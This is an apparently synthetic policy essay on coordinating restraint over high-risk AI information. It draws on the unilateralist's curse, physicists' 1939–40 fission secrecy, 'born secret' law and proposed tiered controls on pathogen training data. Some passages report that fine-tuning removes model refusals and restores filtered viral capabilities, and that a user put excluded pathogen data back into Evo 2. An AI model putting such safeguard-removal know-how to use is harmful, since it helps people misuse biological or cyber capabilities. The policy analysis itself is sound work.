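# International coordination on high-risk AI information, and the prospects for a framework joining governments, industry and academia

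## What counts as high-risk AI information, and why restraint has to be shared

High-risk artificial intelligence (AI) information is information that would materially help someone build, steal, copy or misuse a dangerous AI capability if it spread. Examples include a file containing a finished model and a training trick that can be described in two sentences. Much of this information concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies train. Other groups also hold some of it. Government institutes test the models and keep the results, university laboratories produce data that a developer can train on, and independent researchers find flaws. International coordination means that these holders agree across borders on what to withhold, whom to tell and when.

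Scientists and states tried to restrict high-risk information before AI. Physicists tried to withhold their results on nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940, and American microbiologists paused a line of genetic research in 1974. The attempts in AI range from company pledges to export controls, laws that require permission to pass listed goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Like the earlier restraints, these last only as long as everyone who has the information observes them.

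### The kinds of information

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Developers normally keep the weights on their own or rented servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a thief who copies the file gets a working capability at once, and can run and retrain the model without doing any research. If an intruder downloads the weights of a model that is good at breaking into computers and trains it to stop refusing requests, the developer cannot recall the copy. Deliberate publication is just as irreversible. A company can cut off access to a model that it hosts, but not to copies of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge master's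 dissertation (Kembery, 2024), describes this as "no take-backs", a phrase borrowed from earlier work on open release.

Even when the file is guarded, an outsider can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies warned that China-based companies were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale, according to the NSA's *News & Highlights* page.

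Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make a model better or cheaper to train. They are much harder to protect than weights because they sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and many staff need them to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Experts at their workshop thought that some of the most important ideas could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. A rival who had stolen the method before its publication could have improved every model it trained from then on, but it would not have gained a usable model and would still have needed chips, data and engineers to benefit.

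Once a rival learns an insight, nobody can take it back, but the advantage it gives is temporary. Other researchers may discover it independently, or something better may replace it, within anything from weeks to years. According to figures in the RAND report, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Keeping a technique secret therefore delays rivals, but it is usually hard to know for how long.

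Hazardous training data is even more scattered. If a virology laboratory measures how particular mutations change a virus's ability to spread, a model trained on those measurements might learn to propose more dangerous mutations. Universities, public databases and AI developers can all hold data like this, and it is as easy to copy as any other file. Nobody can get it back once strangers have downloaded it, so the time for restraint is before it is posted. Kembery adds datasets built to remove an existing model's safeguards, a type of hazardous data specific to AI.

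Results of dangerous-capability evaluations are a less obvious example of high-risk information. These evaluations test whether a model can help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The developer usually has the results, and outside testers and AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, may have them too. More detailed results are more dangerous. A thief can learn little from a bare score except which model is worth stealing, but a full record, with the prompts and software tools that got the model through each step of an attack, comes close to instructions for repeating it. Kembery uses the term "capability key" for information that draws unexpected abilities out of a model without much extra computing power, and a detailed test record may well contain one. The record is only text, so anyone with access can pass it on in seconds.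 The developer cannot retract a leaked record, but it can limit the damage by changing the model, provided the model still runs only on servers it controls.

Unlike the information described above, knowledge of unpatched software flaws and failed safeguards can lose most of its danger after a repair. Examples include a flaw that a model finds in a widely used web server before the maker has a fix, and a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse. The finder may be a company, a university researcher, an intelligence agency or a criminal, and can pass the knowledge on in a few lines. How far a leak can be reversed depends on how many of the affected machines receive the patch. A developer can patch a hosted model centrally but, Kembery notes, may be unable to patch weights that people have already downloaded.

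Delaying the spread of information about a flaw is useful even when secrecy is bound to fail. If each person who hears of the flaw tells five others, the fifth round of telling alone reaches 3,125 people, compared with one person if each tells only one. Kembery argues that a head start of days or even hours can decide whether the patch arrives before the harm. In the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which the NSA published, the heads of the Australian, Canadian, New Zealand, UK and US cyber agencies warn that AI keeps shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation.

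### What a whole-of-community framework would be

No single body could restrict all of this information. A government can order a company to guard its model weights but still have no say over a foreign university's virus data. A whole-of-community framework is meant to address this problem. The term has no settled definition, but it is used here to mean an arrangement in which governments, companies and universities each have stated duties over the same high-risk information. These duties can differ. A company might have to store information securely, a university to review research before publication, and a government to promise to protect the test results it receives.

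The closest official wording is the call for a "whole-of-organization and whole-of-society response" in the Five Eyes statement of June 2026, but the resemblance is only partial. The statement, published on the NSA's site, asks boards, executives and software vendors to install patches faster, retire old systems and rehearse for incidents. It concerns resilience to attack, which a society needs when restraint has already failed, and does not mention universities or any duty to withhold information.

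### Why one holdout can undo a restraint

A holdout is a state, company or researcher that declines to join a common restraint. With physical goods, a holdout usually weakens an agreement in proportion to its size. A country that refuses to cut its emissions, for example, adds only its own emissions. With information, even a small holdout can undermine an agreement, because a single release can make the information available to everyone.

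Some simple probability shows how quickly this bites. Suppose n holders each have the same dangerous item, and each releases it, by decision or by accident, with probability p over some period. A given holder keeps it in with probability 1 − p. If the holders act independently, all of them keep it in with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Even if each holder has only a 5% chance of releasing the information, the chance of a release is about 14% with 3 holders, 40% with 10 and 79% with 30. To bring the chance back down to 14% with 30 holders, each would have to cut its own probability from 5% to about 0.5%.

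Holders may also differ in how likely they are to keep quiet. The probability that the information stays unreleased is then the product of their individual probabilities. If one holder is determined to publish, its probability is zero, so the product is zero and release is certain, however careful the others are.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a holdout need not be greedy or reckless. In its model, every agent wants only the common good, and any one of them can take a step, such as publishing a discovery, that affects everybody. The step has a true value V that nobody knows. Each agent estimates V with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, one agent wrongly approves a harmful step with probability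 p = 1 − F(−V), and the chance that at least one of n agents does so is again 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If V is −1 and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly releases the information about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about one half. The unilateralist's curse arises because the most optimistic agent decides the outcome, even though the agents are unbiased on average. The larger the group, the further that agent's estimate tends to lie above the truth.

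A case from 1979 fits the pattern. According to Bostrom and colleagues, probably only four governments then knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and each had chosen not to divulge it. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite, so they pieced the mechanism together and printed it. They were not among the original holders, which shows why the formula needs caution. In it, n counts everyone who could work out the information, and nobody has a list of those people.

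The three propose a "principle of conformity", under which an agent in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough that the group would no longer act too often if everyone did the same. They describe three ways to do this. First, agents can pool their evidence and reasoning. Second, each can correct privately, by asking what the step would be worth if they were the most optimistic person in the group. In one worked case, where true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, two agents should each act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four only if it exceeds 1. Third, agents can keep their own opinions but defer in action to a law, a custom or a majority vote. Microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they stopped work on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, and held to the moratorium until a conference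 at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

Each route has a gap when applied to AI information. Pooling evidence may require sharing the information whose spread is in dispute. Private correction requires each holder to know roughly how many others have the information. Deference to law doesn't solve the problem across borders, because if each laboratory obeys its own government, the most permissive government decides for the world and the curse reappears among governments. Bostrom and colleagues make this last point, and it is the best short argument for an international arrangement over a set of national ones. They also describe the opposite problem, in which any one party can block a step that needs everyone's agreement. A treaty that every signatory must ratify lets the most pessimistic signatory decide, so a framework that waits for unanimity may never start.

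The calculation assumes that holders decide independently, which is doubtful. They read the same papers and hire from the same pool of researchers, so their errors overlap. If all thirty judged identically, the chance of a release would stay at 5% instead of rising to 79%. Competition raises the chance, since a company that expects a rival to publish next month has less reason to wait. Each holder's chance of releasing the information, p, also seems to depend on the number of holders, n. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people, among them elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers. Participants acted alone too often, as the theory predicts, but they also disliked bearing sole responsibility for a bad outcome. This reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high. The experiments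 used hypothetical scenarios and economic games, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a real laboratory. If the effect carries over, a small circle is safer than the formula suggests, and a leak rate per person measured in a small circle will underestimate the rate in a large one.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) accepts the theory but doubts how often it matters. Countries settle many pollution disputes through long negotiations that make them share their estimates, which is roughly what the cure requires. A drug researcher can safely send a doubtful molecule on for further testing because later trials are designed to catch side effects. Armstrong argues that the curse is serious where no such institution checks the decision: with rare but extreme disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. He put future AI in all three groups.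 On his account, the numbers above describe what happens without institutions, and institutions can change them.

### What secrecy costs

Restraint also does harm, because defenders cannot fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. The Five Eyes agencies call their sharing of threat information critical to their collective security. If only the developer sees an evaluation, nobody else can tell whether the test was any good. Kembery cites research by Bucknall and Trager which found that too little access to models frequently limits research on them. He also examines the AI company Conjecture's 2022 policy on handling hazardous information, which left classification largely to an appointed coordinator and provided no accountability if that person got it wrong.

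Rules that confine knowledge to those who already have it protect incumbents, whatever the reason for adopting them. The strongest protections would also change how research works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting insights from the most capable states would require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company with government help might manage that, but most university departments could not and would presumably drop out of the work.

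Bostrom and colleagues consider a historical objection to their own argument. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the consensus, and officials with access to the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, would presumably have voted against Daniel Ellsberg leaking them. They answer that successful defiance may be easier to remember, and that past societies were so deferential that some excess of unilateral action did them good. Neither answer settles the matter for AI. Kembery offers a more usable rule, which is to move fast when a step is reversible and slow down or stop when it is not. For the kinds of information above, this rule favours great caution with weights and hazardous data, but only a short delay in disclosing a software flaw, long enough to patch it.

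Judging a restraint means considering its drawbacks as well as the leaks it prevents, and the parties who declined matter as much as those who agreed. For any attempt, whether by physicists in 1940 or by governments in 2026, we need to find out what the parties restrained, who agreed, who declined, and what followed.

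## Physicists' agreement to withhold fission research, 1939–1940, and the secrecy law that followed

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, can split uranium. News of this process, nuclear fission, reached laboratories on both sides of the Atlantic within weeks. In early 1939 nobody yet knew how many new neutrons a splitting nucleus releases, and some physicists wanted to withhold that number. If on average r of the new neutrons go on to split another nucleus, one fission leads to r^k fissions k rounds later. The reaction dies away if r is below 1, but if r is above 1 it becomes a self-sustaining chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb.

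### Szilard's appeal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist and refugee from the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), found that in 1935 Szilard suggested a pact to British colleagues under which laboratories in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results only with each other. The British thought his reaction would not work, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind, and considered secrecy alien to science. By the time fission made a chain reaction plausible, Szilard was in New York without a job.

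Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says that he and a colleague, Isidor Rabi, went to ask Fermi what he had meant. Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, estimated the chance at ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

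On 2 February 1939 Szilard made a tentative first approach to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led the main French group in Paris. In a letter that survives in their correspondence, Szilard called his message a precaution, explained that some Americans were discussing whether to stop publication, and promised a cable if they decided anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own work on uranium but did not mention secrecy. The French waited some weeks, received no cable and assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in the British journal *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

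The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed for delay. Fermi disagreed but offered to abide by the majority, and he arranged to ask the journal to hold the papers. When news of the French note arrived, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished. He also thought silence would give the Americans leverage, because they could read Joliot's results but he could not read theirs.

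### Who agreed, and why Paris refused

On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and friend of Joliot's collaborator Hans Halban, cabled a proposal to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts.

Most of those the group approached agreed. Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, supported the plan and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could hide important results from military experts, but he drafted a letter telling his institute in Copenhagen to wait. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers,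 and the organisers brought in John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*.

The French did not agree. Weart pieces together several reasons from their later recollections. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues thought that a bomb was many years off but that nuclear power was closer, and that they might lose the money to develop it if others published first. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting. They also expected privately circulated manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

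A press error made agreement harder. Science Service, an American news agency, had wrongly reported that the French result confirmed one the Carnegie group had announced on 24 February. The Carnegie physicists had seen only delayed neutrons, too few to sustain a chain reaction. The French cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. Szilard explained the difference between the two results and asked again, but Joliot replied that he favored publishing at once.

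The official American history, Smyth (1945), *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes Joliot's refusal to one letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Joliot gave a broader reason in a letter to Szilard on 19 April. He accepted the principle of an agreement but thought it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to take up the question. That condition was impossible to meet because some of those laboratories were in Germany, the country from which Szilard wanted to keep the results.

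Weart judges that the scheme came very close to success. That seems generous if success means lasting secrecy, but the Paris and Columbia groups could have achieved a delay of some months. They were the only ones then doing this kind of experiment on fission neutrons, though the French believed that laboratories everywhere were hard at work on it.

George Pegram, the head of the physics department, had to decide whether to publish the Columbia papers, which were still on hold. He chose to publish, partly because of a misunderstanding. Rabi had discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew the Columbia results, and concluded that they had leaked. In fact, Szilard had told Goldhaber about them under a pledge of secrecy. The plan depended on sharing results privately, which an outsider could easily mistake for a leak.

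On 22 April *Nature* printed a second French paper, which estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true value is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. *New report* (2015), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, blames Joliot's publication for starting several powers' weapons programmes. Weart makes the narrower claim that it set off official research into nuclear energy in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Weart's claim is safer because the Columbia papers came out in the same month and would have suggested the same possibility to readers.

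### The reference committee of 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States, which was still neutral, kept publishing. Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium to organise secrecy. The only response came in April 1940 from an admiral attending as an observer, who suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

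Szilard had already begun withholding research. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* a long calculation showing that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and asked the journal not to print it. He persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. A reactor of the kind they planned needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Anderson and Fermi had measured carbon's absorption and found it very low. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but complied when Pegram made the same request. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn common uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it, and he too agreed to delay publication.

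This system of personal requests missed a paper within weeks. On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of Turner's route. They had not connected their work with fission, so they did not think to withhold it. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a more reliable method, in which a committee would review papers before publication. He made the proposal through his seat in the National Research Council, an advisory body of American scientists. (Smyth dates it to April 1940 and Weart to around the beginning of June.) Although no law required them to take part, editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, either directly or through the chairman of the main committee. Breit circulated them to a few specialists, including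 Pegram, Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner, and told the editors the outcome. Journals published the papers judged harmless and withheld the others. According to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*, 237 journals in every field bearing on defence were cooperating within a year.

In an interview (Weart, 1975, *Gregory Breit*), Breit recalled naming his subcommittee after isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He trusted his reviewers without any official clearance. He also remembered some prejudice against Szilard, who had started the effort but was left off the list of people consulted.

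The war was the main reason physicists were more willing to withhold papers than they had been in 1939. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. The war had also stopped the French and British from publishing, so the Americans no longer needed a foreign laboratory's consent. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office, so one cooperative editor could cover most of the field. Tate had been willing in 1939 too, but then each author had to be persuaded separately, whereas now a body with some standing made the decision. Breit also promised that authors would eventually see their papers in print with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Szilard had gone further and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications. The physicists did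 get their credit when many of the withheld papers, including those on the discovery of plutonium, appeared in the *Physical Review* in April 1946 (APS News, 2024).

### What the silence achieved, and what it gave away

The carbon figure is the best evidence that withholding mattered. German physicists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. If Fermi and Anderson had published, the Germans could have found their mistake. Weart thinks this might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI is more doubtful, since the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Allied physicists were also misled by the secrecy. Joliot's collaborators Halban and Lew Kowarski, who escaped to England in 1940, were committed to deuterium, and the British followed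 their lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

Readers noticed that research was missing. TIME magazine reported the "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications and noted that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. In 1940 the *Physical Review* had printed a discovery by the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, with no neutron from outside. According to JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, this important paper then dropped out of public discussion. In the usual account, Flerov searched a university library in early 1942 for responses to it and found none. He noticed that the leading Western physicists had stopped writing about fission altogether, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

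Flerov's inference was right, but it gave him no information about how to build a bomb. Soviet spies supplied that, passing on about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, according to the essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Breit's committee could keep results out of journals, but by then the most valuable work was no longer intended for publication.

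### From voluntary restraint to "born secret"

After the war the American government had to decide which secrets to keep. It released Smyth's history on 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, partly to show former project staff what they could and could not discuss. The Soviets used it as a checklist of problems to solve. Manley (1950), a Los Alamos physicist who worked on declassification, quotes an official committee that doubted whether concealing scientific information could contribute to national security in the long term.

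Congress nevertheless made nuclear secrecy permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954. The Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Unlike other secrets, which an official must classify, Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, wherever that happens, so lawyers call it "born secret".

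According to Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?*, a legal analysis from Princeton University, a person who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so, faces fines and prison. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop anyone who is about to break the law. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

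The doctrine's only real test in court came in 1979, when the government sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland had drawn the article from interviews and public material, and the government argued that the danger lay in combining them. A federal district court agreed and barred publication. The order did not bind publishers the government had not sued, and after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, the government dropped the case. No higher court ever decided whether the doctrine is constitutional.

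### Could the doctrine reach AI?

Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act may already apply. A chatbot that explained how to build a nuclear weapon might be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had assembled the answer from public sources. If the developer hosts the model, the secret might lie only in the outputs, which the developer can filter. Filters on an open-weight model are easy to remove, so if users could extract a bomb design, the weights themselves might count as born secret from the point in training when they encoded it.

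Every step in that argument could be challenged. A court would have to accept that numbers in a file are "data" about weapons design and that publishing the file communicates it. It would also have to find the required state of mind. The judge in the *Progressive* case more or less took "reason to believe" for granted once he had found the article dangerous, and Zhang and Henderson suggest that a court could similarly use AI companies' own public warnings about nuclear risk. That ruling does not bind other courts. Even if the argument succeeded, the Act would cover only nuclear information, not a model's skill at breaking into computers, a dataset on viruses or a cheaper training method.

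Extending secrecy to AI research in general would require a new law. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine whether such a law would violate the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech. They expect courts to treat algorithms, weights and research papers differently.

Algorithms probably count as speech, because people write, read and discuss them. The main precedent is *Bernstein*, a 1990s case in which an academic challenged export rules that required a licence for his encryption program. The courts sided with him, but as Mark and Scher read the appeal ruling, it did not extend protection to object code, the version of a program that only a machine reads. They think weights resemble object code, because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one and they serve as instructions for a computer. Opponents would reply that a language model's whole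 function is expression, so a court cannot separate how the model functions from its speech. *Bernstein* ended before it reached the Supreme Court, which has never ruled on whether software is speech.

The two analyses are in some tension, because Zhang and Henderson's theory requires that weights communicate a secret, while Mark and Scher's requires that weights not communicate ideas between people. A court could reconcile the two, since an encrypted disk can carry a secret without being a form of expression, but a defendant would surely argue that they conflict.

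Research papers would be the hardest to restrict. A ban on publishing them would be a prior restraint, an order that blocks speech in advance, and American courts presume such orders unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Supreme Court justices set the standard for an exception as "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. The newspapers won even though the documents were already classified, so classifying an AI paper would not by itself allow the government to stop a journal from printing it. In September 2025 Mark and Scher thought that the government would struggle to show such damage, because AI had not yet shown destructive power comparable to the bomb's. That judgement depends on the evidence at the time of the lawsuit. Their doubts carry more weight because they support restrictions on dangerous AI research.

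Mark and Scher see better prospects for a licence to release a model. A licensing scheme can be lawful if it has clear standards, quick decisions, access to the courts and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. If judges decide that the scheme targets what a model does, regardless of what it expresses, the government need only show that the rule serves an important interest. If they decide that it targets content, the rule must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in conflict resolution without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think this reasoning could extend to models that help people make biological weapons. It remains unsettled whether a safety test that examines a model's text targets conduct or content.

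American law is therefore likely to allow more control over weights than over the ideas behind them. The First Amendment limits only the government, so it would not restrict a voluntary committee like Breit's as long as officials did not force editors to take part.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The physicists' situation resembles that of AI developers in some respects. They saw a danger before their governments did and could not take back a result once it was in print. An AI laboratory that abruptly stops publishing on a subject also gives rivals the kind of clue Flerov found.

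In 1939 only two groups were running the decisive experiment, and in 1940 one editor's office handled most of the relevant American papers. Many more companies and universities work on AI, and their researchers can post papers online without going through an editor. The French decision still shows the danger of overestimating the number of rivals, since Joliot's team gave up on secrecy partly because it imagined competitors who did not exist.

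The French physicists had commercial motives in 1939, but they were thinking of a future industry, whereas AI companies already sell their models. A dated manuscript in a committee's files can protect a physicist's claim to a discovery, but it can't make up for the customers a company loses while it waits. Commercial interest can also give a firm reason to hide a training method from competitors, though it gives less reason to hold back a product.

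The largest difference is in materials. After the war the Western allies bought most of the world's high-quality uranium ore, so a country that learned how a bomb worked would still struggle to fuel one. The Soviet Union overcame this by using a stolen plutonium design, for which its poorer ore was good enough. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that controls on information and on materials can reinforce each other, and points out that advanced AI does not obviously require a huge industrial effort to purify a rare material. Mark and Scher compare computer chips to fissile material. The comparison holds to some extent for training a frontier model, which takes a great many chips, but it is much weaker once the weights are available to download, because a downloader needs chips only to run the model.

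## Tiered controls on biological data used to train AI models

In February 2026, American and British researchers proposed sorting data on pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), with tighter controls at each higher level (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*). Their proposal calls for deciding who may use a dataset before a laboratory collects it, whereas Gregory Breit's wartime committee reviewed papers that physicists had already written. The levels would apply only to new data and would leave the vast majority of biological data open. Like the American "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons data, they would restrict some information from the moment it exists, but qualified researchers outside government could still work with it.

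### Why leaving data out of training is not enough

The proposal assumes that a model's dangerous abilities depend on the data it learned from. It mainly concerns specialised biological models, which have similar designs to chatbots but learn from DNA or protein sequences. Scientists use them to predict the effects of mutations or to design new proteins. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that such models do not represent a user's intent and cannot refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from outside them.

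Some developers have already acted on this premise by leaving out data on viruses. The training data for ESM3, a model that generates proteins, excluded viral proteins. The data for Evo 2, which learns from whole genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi). Both models then did worse on tests involving viruses. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the proposal, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers have had to guess what to exclude because there is no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky.

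Excluding biological data from training can make an AI model less competitive. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes the main option as dropping large swaths of data, whereas the most competitive AI systems learn from all the data available. Exclusion can also fail quickly. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, a user put the missing pathogen data back into Evo 2 within a month of its publication and shared the resulting model.

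More systematic evidence came in October 2026 from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), which studied protein models of several sizes trained without viral proteins. The models became noticeably worse at tasks on viral proteins, especially those from viruses that infect humans, but kept most of their ability on other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models. However, fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data) restored the lost performance at modest cost, even in the largest model. The researchers conclude that excluding the data is moderately effective but not durable. This matters for open-weight release because developers have sometimes cited such exclusion as a reason why publishing a model's weights is safe, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight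 biological models* (2026), a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Anyone who wants to undo the exclusion of data from a model's training needs computing power and the missing data. Computing power is cheap at this scale, so Bloomfield and colleagues concentrate on the data, which takes money and expertise to produce. Two of them also worked on the October study, whose results support their argument that developers cannot solve the problem alone. But the sequences used to restore the models in that study were already public, and the proposed levels would not cover them.

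### The five levels

Each level keeps the restrictions of the one below it and adds more.

| Level | Broad kind of data | Access rule | Main technical restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Logs of use, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour, risk scoring, a record of the user's purpose |
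| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accredited identity | Hardware security keys, watermarks, alerts that work across institutions |
| BDL-3 | Data on how viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and medicines | Approval of each use | A secure research environment, protected hardware, decoy records, checks on how a user types and moves the cursor |
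| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than known natural strains | Pre-screening | Full records of the data's origin, facial recognition, joint detection of misuse by several institutions |

The names are modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for physical containment, but the two scales are unrelated, so an experiment at biosafety level 3 does not necessarily produce BDL-3 data.

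Several of the tools are immature, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge. A watermark hidden in a sequence should let officials trace a leaked copy, but it may not survive editing or laboratory work. Decoy records can expose an intruder, but they can also mislead a scientist who uses them by mistake. Protected hardware is meant to hide raw data even from the people who run the computers, but keeping it hidden throughout a research project may be impossible.

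The ranking of the levels is also uncertain. Functional data, which records what a virus or its parts actually do, generally ranks above bare genetic sequences, on the reasoning that cells and organisms are so complex that a model could hardly work out from a sequence alone how a virus will behave. Yet several existing models predict the fitness of viruses from sequences alone, and Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise the framework if models can generalise well enough from such data. The experiments on ESM3 and Evo 2 removed sequences, which are BDL-1 data, so they support the premise that training data matters but don't show that functional data deserves the strictest controls. The proposal describes the levels as hypotheses for further testing.

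### One dataset, from the laboratory to a company

Suppose a university laboratory in the United States plans to measure how well natural variants of a human virus evade the immune system. Before collecting any data, the head of the laboratory would classify the planned data, ideally with a simple tool from a new Pathogen Data Board. Congress would instruct this independent board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics to write the rules. Data on immune evasion in a human virus would probably fall under BDL-3. The data would fall under BDL-1 if the laboratory only sequenced the virus, and under BDL-4 if it studied variants that evade immunity better than known natural strains.

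An institutional or regional committee then checks the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board reviews the more worrying kinds of experiment. The laboratory can appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues include these rights because of complaints about the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data and whose refusals are hard to challenge. They also want an arbiter that, unlike the NIH, doesn't fund the research it judges.

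The laboratory might still struggle with the first step. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing American policy for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, which leaves too much to local opinion, but their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase. They expect the Board to replace this wording with objective rules that name virus families, types of data and quantities. Those rules are the hardest part of the classification, and they have not been written yet.

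The laboratory then stores the measurements in a trusted research environment, a secured computing system where approved users run their programs on the data and take away only results that have passed a check. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. The environment accepts no incoming internet connections and by default holds only the variables the research needs. A small laboratory could not afford to build one, so Congress would pay for a shared platform, and user fees could keep it running.

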